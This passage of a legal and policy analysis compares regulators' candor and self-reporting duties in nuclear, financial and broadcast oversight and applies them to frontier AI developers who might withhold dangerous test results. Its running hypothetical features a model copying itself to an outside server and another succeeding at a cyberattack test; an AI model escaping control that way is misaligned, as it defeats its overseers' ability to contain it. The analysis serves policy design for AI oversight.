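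The policy that the Commission approved alongside the 1987 rule graded bad information on two scales at once. One was the conduct of the company's officials, and the other was what the agency would have done with the truth:

| Severity level | Conduct of company officials | Likely effect of the correct information |
|---|---|---|
| II | Careless disregard for whether the information was complete or accurate | Regulatory action, such as an order to justify keeping the license, or a different regulatory position |
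| III | Inadequate actions that fall short of careless disregard | A reconsidered position or substantial further inquiry, such as another inspection |
| IV | No particular fault needed | Less than at level III, but of more than minor significance |

Either column was enough to place a violation at level II or III. Willful failures and failures involving very significant information belonged at level I or II. "Careless disregard" meant something close to recklessness, so ordinary negligence didn't qualify.

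On this scale, the twenty-hour test would be at level III if it would have prompted more testing, even if everyone had acted carefully. It would rise to level II if the executive who signed the report had been reckless about its accuracy. The grading keeps liability strict but makes the penalty depend on fault.

The 1987 policy was more lenient about oral statements, because people speaking in a meeting have no time to reflect or to have a manager check their words. The NRC normally wouldn't punish a mistake in an unsworn oral statement unless the speaker had been at least careless in this sense, or the mistake involved significant information from a company official. "Official" included first-line supervisors. The NRC could also send the company a transcript or meeting summary. If the company then left an error in it uncorrected, the NRC could act even if the original mistake was innocent.

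The agency was also usually lenient if the company promptly found and fixed an error before the agency relied on the information or raised a question about it. Cruise wouldn't have qualified, because California had to ask for more footage before it got the full video.

### How the NRC used its powers before 1987

In December 1986 Lando Zech, then the NRC's chairman, sent a congressman a list of every enforcement action the agency had taken over material false statements. Zech (1986) describes 25 cases, 20 of them about nuclear power plants. No power company lost a license in any of them. Consumers Power came closest when the NRC modified its construction permits for the Midland plant in 1979, partly because of a false statement about the soil fill under important structures.

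The fines varied widely. Boston Edison paid $550,000 in 1982, including $250,000 for a false written statement about its Pilgrim plant and a later failure to report that the plant was breaking a rule. A Nebraska utility paid $100,000 for a false statement about whether its emergency warning system worked. In seven of the power plant cases, the list records only a notice of violation. One of these concerned Pacific Gas & Electric, whose representatives told NRC staff at a 1981 meeting that they hadn't received drafts of a consultant's report, although company officials had.

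The one license the NRC did revoke belonged to American Testing Laboratories, whose laboratory manager had lied to an inspector. The agency suspended the license in June 1983, partly because of the lie, and revoked it that December.

Twenty-five cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the false statements weren't equally bad. But it's much easier to close a testing laboratory than a power station that a region depends on for electricity, and the NRC had other ways to pressure a plant. A widely used AI model would be more like the power station, so the threat of revocation might matter mainly as a reason for its developer to accept smaller sanctions.

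The NRC could also act against individuals. In 1985 it ordered that a radiation safety officer at Pittsburgh Testing Labs be removed from licensed work for making false statements to inspectors about unqualified staff and work at an unlicensed location. The agency doesn't need to find deliberate misconduct before taking enforcement action against reactor operators with personal licenses (NRC 1997).

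### What makes the duty enforceable

Much of what nuclear companies tell the NRC concerns physical things that an inspector can look at. Niagara Mohawk assured the agency that it would finish certain plant modifications by a set date, but it didn't install the equipment on time. Carolina Power and Light wrote that it had corrected a list of safety equipment, but six months later the list still had errors. An inspector could find either falsehood by checking the company's statement on site. An AI developer's claim that its model can't do something is much harder to check, because the answer depends on how long the test ran, which tools the model had and how hard the testers tried.

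The records a company must keep matter at least as much as the information it submits. Paragraph (a) covers both, so a company can't escape the rule by keeping a false file and never submitting it. One commenter in 1987 predicted a "compliance nightmare" if the NRC applied the standard to internal quality assurance files. The Commission replied that an incomplete quality file was already a violation and that the rule created no new records. Inspectors can compare the required records with the company's reports. But for internal files, the duty covers only records that other rules require. A candor condition on AI developers would need a similar list of required records, because without one a developer could comply by writing little down.

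Nuclear plants are also few, large and impossible to move. Their owners apply under oath, their operators hold personal licenses, and the agency deals with the same companies for decades. Frontier AI is similar in that very few companies can train the models, but a model can change in an afternoon and run in many data centers at once.

### What the rewriting of NRC rules has changed

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 23, 2026. In March 2026, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, 11 unfinished rules affected the part of the regulations that contains section 50.9.

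The candor duties seem to have remained in place so far. The parallel rules for materials and for reactor designs still contained both duties in July and August 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists ten changes in a broad reactor proposal that the NRC announced in September, none of them to section 50.9.

Enforcement looks fairly steady too. The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, compared with 73 in 2024, though Morgan Lewis's figures cover all kinds of violation and don't show how many involved inaccurate or incomplete information. The agency revised its enforcement policy in February 2026, and the summary of changes in NRC (2026) doesn't mention such information. The summary describes the revision as a staff initiative, and the public commented on the proposals years before the executive order.

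Changes around the duty to provide complete and accurate information may matter more. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the NRC narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. This should speed up licensing, but it also leaves fewer outside experts to notice when an application omits something.

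The September proposal could weaken the duty more directly. It would update the rules for reporting defects and nonemergency events, and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping. Paragraph (a) would no longer cover records that the NRC stopped requiring, unless the company submitted them anyway. If a specific rule no longer required a company to report an event, paragraph (b) would apply, and the company would have to notify the NRC only if its own staff had recognized the event as significant.

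## What do financial supervisors expect firms to volunteer?

British financial regulators require a bank or insurer to tell them anything about itself that they would reasonably expect to hear, even if nobody at the firm has worked out why it matters. This is broader than the NRC's rule, which requires a company to volunteer a fact only once it has recognized that the fact is significant.

Two regulators enforce this duty. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks, insurers and major investment firms are financially sound. In April 2013 they replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which brought two of the three cases below.

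### A broad principle and the rules beneath it

Principle 11 of the FCA's rulebook requires firms to be open and cooperative with their regulators and to disclose anything about themselves "of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice." The PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 is almost identical. According to the FCA's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements*, the principle also applies to a firm's unregulated business and takes into account the activities of other companies in its group. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would struggle to avoid disclosing an awkward test by moving it to a sister company.

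The same chapter of the rulebook spells out much of what the principle requires, partly in binding rules. A firm must notify the FCA immediately if it significantly breaks a rule, if it learns that another authority is investigating it, or if something could have serious financial consequences for other firms or the financial system. For the first and last of these, the duty begins when the firm "becomes aware, or has information which reasonably suggests" that the event has happened or may happen in the foreseeable future. A firm that has the warning signs in its files can therefore break the notification rule even if it has not drawn the obvious conclusion, though it would not violate the NRC's paragraph (b).

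The rest is guidance on what Principle 11 covers, such as new types of product, major outsourcing and significant failures in a firm's controls. The FCA expects firms to raise relevant matters before they make internal or external commitments. Firms can do this orally or in writing, but they are responsible for communicating clearly. Cruise's method of playing a video and waiting for questions wouldn't meet that standard.

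The PRA has its own list, which includes significant rule breaches and planned steps that would materially change a group's capital.

Other rules cover the quality of the information. According to an older version on the PRA's rulebook site, their purpose is to make firms take due care over accuracy and provide accurate, complete information. The accuracy rule is gentler than the NRC's strict standard, because a firm that took reasonable care doesn't break it by making a mistake. But if the firm later learns that it may have given the FCA false, misleading, incomplete or inaccurate information, it must tell the FCA immediately. Under that rule, Cruise would have had to contact California's regulators again as soon as its lawyer noticed that no regulator had "clued in."

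The duty is also tied to the firm's permission to operate. According to the PRA's *PRIN Principles for Businesses*, an older text of the principles, a firm's readiness to follow them is a critical factor when it applies for permission, and a breach may raise doubts about whether it is still fit to hold that permission. In practice, regulators usually fine firms, as they did in all three cases here.

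### Prudential's secret bid

In early 2010 Prudential, one of Britain's largest insurers, tried to buy the Asian insurer AIA from the American group AIG for $35.5 billion. It planned to raise £14.5 billion by selling new shares to its shareholders, the largest such sale ever attempted in Britain. The deal could also have changed who controlled Prudential's British insurance company, which had 7 million customers, and this would have required the FSA's consent.

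The FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) describes how Prudential kept putting off telling the FSA about its planned deal. On January 31 its directors agreed that a leak was the main risk to the deal and that it might come from the FSA. The next day its adviser, Credit Suisse, recommended telling the FSA by February 3. Prudential held off because it thought the deal was still too uncertain. Later timetables put the approach on February 15, then February 24, February 26 and finally March 1, the day Prudential planned to sign.

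On February 12 Prudential's chief executive and another director went to the FSA's annual meeting about the group's strategy. Officials asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and plans to raise capital. The two men discussed Asia at length and didn't mention AIA. The same day, Prudential sent AIG a revised proposal that gave the $35.5 billion price.

Prudential had told its largest shareholder about the deal by February 17. It told the FSA on the afternoon of February 27, after the media had reported the deal that morning.

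The FSA fined the insurance company £16 million, about 1.5% of its net profit for 2010. It also fined the listed parent company £14 million under a separate rule and censured the chief executive. The FSA accepted that the breaches were neither deliberate nor reckless, that the insurer hadn't profited from its silence, and that the markets hadn't been harmed. But it objected that officials had to judge a huge and complicated deal in a hurry, which created a serious risk of a wrong decision. Prudential abandoned the deal in June, after AIG refused to lower the price.

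### Is "reasonably expect" too vague?

Prudential argued that Principle 11 was too vague to punish anyone under in these circumstances, because a firm should be able to predict whether its conduct will break a rule. The FSA was accusing it of missing the "earliest opportunity" to speak. The FSA's own guidance on changes of control used that phrase, but the minimum it set was to have the discussion before concluding a formal agreement, and Prudential hadn't concluded one. Prudential also argued that any sensible test must depend on how likely a deal is, since a regulator doesn't need to hear about every takeover a board considers, however remote.

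The FSA replied that the duty was broad but clear. A firm would be liable only if it should reasonably have realized that it had to disclose, so an honest firm facing an obscure question had some protection. Whether a firm had to disclose a deal depended on the deal's likelihood, its size and its possible effect on the financial system. The FSA also said that the duty was part of an ongoing dialogue and "continuous contact" with firms. A firm that isn't sure whether its regulator would want to know something can usually ask.

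Prudential had a respectable case on timing alone. The FSA conceded that it couldn't punish conduct its guidance permitted, then declined to decide whether Prudential had met the guidance's minimum. Prudential's conduct at the strategy meeting is much harder to defend, because the "earliest opportunity" surely includes a meeting at which the regulator is asking about the subject.

Prudential's other excuses were also weak. It had told AIG that its willingness to consult its two largest shareholders showed how serious it was, which seems inconsistent with its claim that the deal was speculative. It also pointed out that the FSA had seemed unconcerned about an earlier bid for AIA in 2009, but the FSA replied that Prudential had told it at the time that there was no bid. Prudential referred the case to a tribunal but withdrew, so no judge ruled on the vagueness argument.

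The duty to self-report still draws complaints. In *Self-reporting obligations for regulated financial services firms*, the law firm Mills & Reeve calls it a potential "minefield" because firms don't want to alarm a regulator over nothing but can face sanctions if they stay quiet.

Since June 1, 2026, FCA guidance has set numerical thresholds for part of the duty. Firms should report problems that may harm at least 40% of a product's customers, lead to compensation of £10 million or half the product's annual revenue, or cost two or more consumers over £10,000 each.

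These thresholds make clear when a firm should report, but firms may still have to report issues that fall below them. The FCA's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) says firms must use their judgment and report such issues if they may point to a recurring or systemic problem, which leaves firms to guess what the FCA would want. Many smaller firms had worried that the proposed thresholds were too high and would lead to underreporting. Others wanted clearer definitions of terms such as a "significant spike" in complaints. The FCA clarified several terms but also widened one trigger from harm that is "likely" to harm that "may" happen.

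For AI, the standard would be easy to apply to the developer whose model succeeded in the twenty-hour cyberattack test. The developer has the result, and any regulator concerned about cyberattacks would expect to hear of it, even if the developer had filed no report on the subject. The standard's vagueness would matter more if the model had done only slightly better than expected in a short test, because engineers might disagree about whether the result was an early warning or noise.

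### Goldman Sachs and the notice that nobody passed on

Prudential's leaders knew about the bid and chose to wait before disclosing it, while people at Goldman Sachs who knew about a problem assumed that someone else would report it.

In September 2009, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sent Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman employee, a Wells Notice, which warns the recipient that SEC staff intend to recommend legal action. Tourre had worked in New York on Abacus, an investment linked to subprime mortgages, and the staff suspected that investors had received misleading information about it. He had since moved to London, in a role that required approval from the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA). Goldman's London company told the FSA about the notice only on April 16, 2010, the day the SEC sued and the matter became public.

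According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2010), several senior managers in London had known about the notice for months. They understood the legal department was dealing with it and assumed the right people would find out. Staff in New York saw an American regulator looking into an American product and didn't focus on what it might mean in London. Nobody told the London compliance department, whose job was to decide what the FSA needed to know.

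The FSA fined the London company £17.5 million, reduced from £25 million because it settled early. The FSA found that the breach of Principle 11 was inadvertent and that the managers' assumption wasn't unreasonable. But the fine also covered breaches of two other principles, which require firms to act with due care and to organize their affairs responsibly. The company had no reliable way of passing the news to the staff who would report it.

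That combination also prevents a company from using ignorance as an excuse. If it says that its researchers never told the person who writes to the regulator, it admits that it breached its separate duty to maintain working internal channels.

### The American approach

Goldman also broke an American rule over the same notice. Brokerage firms must report an employee's Wells Notice on a standard form, Form U4, within 30 days of learning of it. Goldman updated Tourre's form more than seven months after it learned of his notice. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerages, fined Goldman over the notices to Tourre and one other employee (*Goldman Sachs to Pay $650,000 for Failing to Disclose Wells Notices*).

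This rule was about as precise as a reporting rule can be, since it specified a document, a form and a deadline. Goldman failed to comply because nobody had informed the team responsible for registering employees, which is also why it failed to tell the FSA. A clearer rule probably helps a firm decide what to report, but it does little if the people who should make that decision never hear about the matter.

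American bank supervision depends less on a general written duty to volunteer information. Examiners have broad legal access to a bank's books, records and staff, and the largest banks have teams of examiners assigned to them all year. Banks can show examiners privileged documents without losing the privilege against everyone else. It is a crime to make false entries in a bank's records with intent to deceive, or to corruptly obstruct an examination. Examiners also give each bank a confidential rating that reflects the quality of its management, so a bank that is evasive with them can suffer for it without any public case about candor. A poor rating can hold up a merger or raise the bank's deposit insurance costs.

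The two countries' systems overlap a good deal. Knowingly or recklessly misleading British regulators is also a crime, and the PRA can enter a firm's premises during reasonable business hours, with or without notice. American banks must also report specified events, such as suspicious transactions. But the American approach relies more on examiners to find problems, so it needs many skilled examiners. The SAFE AI Act's plan to place government evaluators inside AI companies is closer to the American approach than to Principle 11.

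### What continuous supervision catches

A regulator can learn a lot from constant contact with a firm, but the firm can still hide a lot, as the case of the Bank of London, a start-up bank, shows. In March 2026 the PRA fined the bank and its parent company £2 million, and would have fined them £12 million if they could have afforded it.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2026) describes a bank that was repeatedly short of money. It needed £38 million of capital to leave a restricted start-up phase. In January 2023 it told the PRA that it had the money, and a senior manager supported this with falsified documents. But £20.5 million was in a law firm's account under the investors' control, and it didn't reach the bank until February 28, after the PRA had lifted the restrictions. Executives told themselves that the bank had been in "self-imposed mobilisation" during February, meaning that it hadn't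 really opened yet and so didn't need to report the shortfall.

A year later the bank had about £1 million of its own cash available, enough for seven days of operations but not for the January payroll. Finance staff freed some money set aside as collateral, which made the cash last until May 1. Executives then held daily crisis calls under the name Project Rainbow and required participants to sign nondisclosure agreements. The question of notifying the regulators had come up in an internal presentation, but the bank never told the PRA about its solvency worries or the project.

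The PRA caught part of the deception through routine supervision. On March 1, 2024, the bank's parent reported that £6 million of new capital had arrived in February. A separate regulatory return, filed on March 21, showed the money arriving by the end of March. The PRA noticed the mismatch, asked for proof and put the bank on its watchlist within two weeks. In May it told the bank it could no longer trust the bank's reporting, and required it to hold more capital. The PRA learned of Project Rainbow only later, when its investigators read the bank's internal emails.

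The penalty covered false documents and weak finances as well as the failure to disclose, so it doesn't show how large a penalty the PRA would impose for nondisclosure alone. The case shows that regular returns are good for exposing inconsistent figures but much less useful for finding a fact that the firm has left out of all of them.

A new AI regulator would start without most of this. British financial firms have a "usual supervisory contact" they can telephone, regular meetings about strategy, and past cases that show what the regulator cares about. Their supervisors can compare new returns with earlier ones and apply detailed rules on what counts as capital. An AI regulator would have few earlier filings to compare and no measures as settled as these. The phrase "what the regulator would reasonably expect" would mean little until the regulator had spent some time telling developers what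 it expected.

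## When does staying silent break the rule?

Britain's Principle 11 is one of the more demanding forms a candor rule can take. A regulator can instead require only that a company not lie, that it not tell half-truths, that it answer questions completely, or that it correct earlier statements that turn out to be wrong.

### One bad result in ten

Suppose a developer tests ten times whether its new model can copy itself to an outside server without help. The model fails nine times and succeeds once. Assuming the success is material, the developer's options narrow as a law adds each duty to the ones above it:

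| Duty | What the developer must do | How it could still keep the success to itself |
|---|---|---|
| No lies | Not claim that the model failed every time | Report, truthfully, that the model failed nine times |
| No half-truths | Report the success if it reports the nine failures | Leave self-copying out of the report |
| Complete answers | Describe all ten runs if the regulator asks about them | Hope that nobody asks |
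| Correction | Update the regulator if it said after nine runs that the model had never copied itself | Never raise the subject in the first place |
| Volunteering | Report the success without being asked | Argue that the result isn't significant |

Without the last duty, the others leave a developer that reports on self-copying in detail worse off than one that never mentions it. The developer that reports risks telling a half-truth and has to keep its account up to date, while the silent one risks nothing unless somebody asks.

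### Half-truths and pure omissions

The US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence in a case about fuel oil. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a company that stored fuel, including a heavy oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulfur limit for ship fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this high-sulfur oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

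Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie for fraud. An SEC rule called Item 303 requires companies to describe known trends that are likely to affect their revenue. Moab argued that Macquarie had broken this rule and had therefore also broken the SEC's antifraud rule, which bans false statements, as well as omissions that make "statements made" misleading.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission doesn't violate that part of the antifraud rule, even if some other rule required the company to speak. The Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, but telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

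Moab and the federal government argued that investors know Item 303 makes companies disclose all such trends, so a report that omits one implies that no trends exist beyond those it lists. This is surely how many people read a mandatory report. But the justices thought this argument would turn every missing fact into a half-truth, and that Congress had shown elsewhere that it could punish silence when it wanted to. A different securities law expressly covers a company that leaves out a fact "required to be stated" when it registers shares for sale.

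The decision limits private lawsuits under one clause, and the SEC can still enforce Item 303. But if an AI law combines a list of required disclosures with a general ban on misleading statements, a court could likewise decide that leaving out a required fact doesn't violate the ban. It would be safer to make the omission a separate violation with its own penalty.

The justices also declined to say when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth. If the developer writes that it tested for self-copying and considers the risk low, that is probably a half-truth, because readers will assume that the tests support the conclusion. If it writes only that its safety team evaluated the model before release, it is much less clear whether that is a half-truth.

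### The FCC's candor rules

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters and telecommunications companies, has rules for all five duties. The main rule bans lies and half-truths in investigations and licensing cases. A spoken statement breaks this rule only if the speaker meant to deceive. A written statement also breaks the rule if the company had no reasonable basis for believing it was true, so a company has to check its facts before filing them (Federal Register, 2003).

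The FCC exempted general rulemaking from this rule because it didn't want arguments about truthfulness to discourage people from joining policy debates. An AI regulator probably ought to do the same, since developers and their critics will make many disputable claims about what the rules should be.

Under a companion rule, the FCC can demand written statements of fact from broadcasters. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial and significant changes in information furnished by applicants to the Commission* requires applicants to keep a pending application accurate and complete, and normally gives them at most 30 days to correct it. The FCC has read this second rule to mean that applicants must volunteer any fact that might affect its decision, even if no form requires it. A company called RKO General lost a television station because of that reading.

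### How RKO lost its Boston license

RKO, a subsidiary of General Tire & Rubber, wanted to renew its license for WNAC-TV in Boston. In December 1975 a competitor for the license asked the FCC to examine claims that General Tire had bribed officials and kept secret accounts. The SEC was already looking into General Tire, which had responded to its first inquiries in May 1975. In January 1976 RKO told the FCC that the claims had "no factual or legal foundation." The next month the SEC opened a formal investigation, and General Tire told its shareholders about the SEC's preliminary findings. RKO didn't tell the FCC about them until May 1976. General Tire later admitted to extensive misconduct.

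In 1980 the FCC refused to renew RKO's licenses in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. The D.C. Circuit rejected most of the FCC's reasons in *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981) but upheld the loss of the Boston license for "lack of candor through omission." The Supreme Court left that ruling in place, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court lets license removal stand at Boston TV outlet* (1982).

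RKO's main defense was that its statements were technically correct, because its competitor had the burden of proving the charges. The judges considered this irrelevant, because a license applicant has to supply the facts regardless of who has the burden of proof. RKO also said it hadn't misled anyone, but the judges cited a 1946 Supreme Court decision, which held that the fact of concealment may matter more than the facts concealed. They also didn't accept RKO's claim that it had merely followed its lawyers' advice.

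The FCC didn't need to prove that RKO's officials knew about the misconduct. Even if General Tire had withheld that information from RKO, its subsidiary, RKO was still responsible for what it told the FCC. An AI developer under the same rule couldn't blame its parent company for not disclosing the tenth run to it.

But the court upheld the decision on narrow grounds. The FCC had found a lack of candor without holding a formal hearing, and the court allowed this only because the documents already before the agency proved the omissions. It said the FCC could skip a hearing again only if the misconduct was blatant and took place in front of the agency, the company knew what it was accused of, and it had a chance to respond. The court sent the Los Angeles and New York cases back to the FCC because RKO's evasions had occurred in the Boston proceeding.

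RKO's duty to volunteer information also depended on having an application pending. Broadcasters had to renew their licenses every three years, so the duty kept returning. If an AI license had no expiry date, the law would need to impose the duty on license holders as well as applicants.

### A license lost over incomplete answers

The FCC still revokes permissions for lack of candor. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the FCC's decision to revoke the US certificates of a Chinese state-owned carrier's subsidiary. National security was the main ground, and lack of candor was a separate ground.

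The FCC had asked who controlled the subsidiary and who could see its American customers' records. It considered the answers incomplete and asked again. The subsidiary had said that only it and its parent had access to the records, but a confidentiality agreement it had initially failed to disclose gave a different affiliate access too. The court decided that the company had been given enough opportunities to explain itself and wasn't entitled to another chance to comply before losing the certificates.

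One judge dissented because the statute lets the FCC grant these certificates but doesn't expressly authorize it to revoke them on its own initiative. Congress could prevent the same dispute over AI licenses by explicitly including the power to revoke them.

Rothauser (2026), in *FCC Considers Revoking Texas Radio Station Licenses*, reports that as recently as January 2026 the FCC sent a proposed transfer of control involving three Texas radio stations to a hearing, partly over suspected misrepresentation and lack of candor. The stations could lose their licenses.

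### Why doesn't silence give a company away?

According to a well-known argument in economics, a duty to volunteer information is unnecessary if companies can't lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

Suppose every developer has a safety score for its model, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishing them costs nothing. If nobody publishes, customers will assume each model scores 0.5, the average, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. Those still silent now average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has no reason to publish, and customers can infer its score from its silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

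The argument assumes that customers know the developer has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't harm the company's future earnings. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), Dye's answer is that outsiders who can't tell whether a company has any information can't tell whether a silent company is withholding something or has nothing to disclose. A developer with a bad score can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

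A simple version of the model shows how much they can hide. Suppose a developer has a score with probability *p*, and a developer without one can't prove that it has none. Developers with scores below some cutoff *t* stay silent, which leaves two silent groups:

- developers with no score, who make up 1 − *p* of the total and whose models average 1/2
- developers hiding a score below *t*, who make up *pt* of the total and whose models average *t*/2

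Outsiders value every silent developer at the average of the two groups, weighted by their size. A developer whose score is exactly *t* must do equally well by publishing or hiding it, so *t* equals that average:

*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives

(*p*/2)*t*² + (1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0

and the positive solution is *t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

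| Chance that a developer has a score (*p*) | Cutoff below which it hides the score (*t*) | Share of all developers hiding a score | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

When more developers test their models, it becomes harder for each one to hide a bad score. But the share of all developers hiding one is about the same at *p* = 0.9 as at *p* = 0.5, because more of them have a bad score to hide. That share falls substantially only when nearly everyone tests. Silence still becomes much more suspicious as testing spreads, which would help a regulator decide whom to investigate first.

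Required testing produces results that might not otherwise exist and makes ignorance a less believable excuse. A duty to volunteer information targets results that developers are hiding, but it can't reveal a result if the developer never ran the test.

A regulator could also ask every developer whether it ran the test and what happened. A developer with a bad result would then have to reveal it, refuse to answer or lie. But the regulator can ask only about tests it has thought of. If an engineer discovers the self-copying by accident while testing something else, nobody outside the company has reason to suspect the result exists. In the model's terms, *p* is very low for discoveries like this, so a duty to volunteer them is the main way for the regulator to learn of them.

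Voluntary disclosure is less reliable in practice than in the model. Real developers have many results to choose from, and *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out that they can highlight favorable benchmarks while underreporting safety risks. Customers also may not punish silence about a danger that would mostly affect other people.

### Would a broad duty flood the regulator?

A company that fears punishment for leaving something out can protect itself by disclosing everything. Industry groups made a similar argument in the Macquarie case, saying that allowing investors to sue over omissions would flood the courts and dilute meaningful disclosure (Wolters Kluwer, 2024).

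The danger is smaller if only the regulator can enforce the duty, because it can tell companies what to stop sending. But a developer could still put the tenth run on page 4,000 of an attachment and claim to have disclosed it. The duty should therefore require developers to state each significant result plainly at the front of the report. The NRC's "identified" limit would reduce the paperwork too, but it would also excuse oversights.

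### Is a duty to report "significant" facts too vague?

RKO's case suggests how American courts might treat a broad trigger such as "significant." The court readily enforced a duty to report facts of "decisional significance," because competitors had already raised the allegations and RKO couldn't have doubted that they were relevant. But it refused to let the FCC disqualify RKO for trade practices from the early 1960s that became clearly improper only later.

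If an AI regulator had already told the industry it was worried about self-copying, it could therefore probably punish a developer for hiding the tenth run. Its case would be weaker if the developer had hidden a strange new behavior that nobody had yet recognized as dangerous. The regulator could add that behavior to a published list, but the addition would apply only to future reports.

### Does the First Amendment get in the way?

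The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak, and Elon Musk's company xAI is testing how far this protection goes. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) explains. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, claiming that it unconstitutionally compels speech and is unconstitutionally vague, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

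In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. But Lawfare reports that the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win its First Amendment claim. Swift (2026) wrote in late July that an appeals court was about to consider the case, the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach that stage.

The outcome depends largely on how strictly the court reviews the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues for a relaxed standard when a law requires accurate information about a commercial product, and thinks AB 2013 would meet it. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry a ruling could endanger disclosure laws far beyond training data.

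A candor condition should be easier to defend than AB 2013, because it would require developers to report to a regulator rather than to publish. LawAI describes the First Amendment problem as arising when the government compels a company to publish information about its products. A confidential report that the regulator needs to decide on a license is closer to what RKO owed the FCC. The condition could still be open to a First Amendment challenge, especially if the regulator later publishes the report or requires the developer to endorse the government's view of a risk. Requiring a developer to state that its model copied itself in one run out of ten would be easier to defend than requiring it to call the model dangerous.

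## What do frontier AI laws say about false and misleading statements?

California, New York and Illinois forbid AI developers to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they mostly don't forbid developers to stay silent about it. The European Union's AI Act is stricter in one respect, because it allows heavy fines for developers that give the authorities incomplete answers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
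|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Which statements? | Any about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it; for large developers, also any about following their own framework | Same as California | Same as California | Answers to the Commission's requests for information |
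| Do omissions count? | Only if they make a statement misleading | Same as California | Same as California | Yes, if they leave an answer incomplete |
| State of mind | None stated, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Same as California | Same as California | Intent or negligence |
| Who enforces? | State attorney general, in court | State attorney general, in court | State attorney general, in court | European Commission |
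| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks | August 2, 2026, for the power to fine |

### One ban in three states

*California SB 53* (2025) bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The harm must also come from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without real human oversight, or escaping control.

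The ban covers interviews, blog posts and letters to a regulator as well as official filings, so it is broader than the clause in H.R. 9925 that covers only transparency reports. But it applies only to statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that lied about a model's tendency to commit petty fraud wouldn't break it.

The good-faith exception also requires that the statement was reasonable, so a sincere but careless statement can break the law. This makes the standard close to negligence.

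According to National Law Review, the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents they produced under the Act. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's wording. It drops "omissions", which helps developers that withhold information, but it also drops "knowingly" and the limit to official documents, so developers are more exposed when they make careless statements.

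Illinois adopted the same ban in July 2026. It did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The missing word "omissions" matters less when a developer has to publish information on the subject anyway. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its framework and their results. All three states penalize a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document," and a report that leaves out one of those assessments doesn't comply, even if nothing in it is misleading. This avoids the problem in the Macquarie case, where leaving an item out of a mandatory report didn't count as a misleading statement.

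If the twenty-hour cyberattack test was part of such an assessment and pointed to a catastrophic risk, a developer that reported only the failed two-hour test would probably commit two violations, one for telling a half-truth and one for omitting the twenty-hour result. As under H.R. 9925, a developer could more easily leave out an informal test.

The ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but all three laws penalize only companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that lied about the dangers of its frontier model would break the law but owe no penalty under it, although other laws against deceiving customers might apply.

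### How a framework turns a promise into a statement

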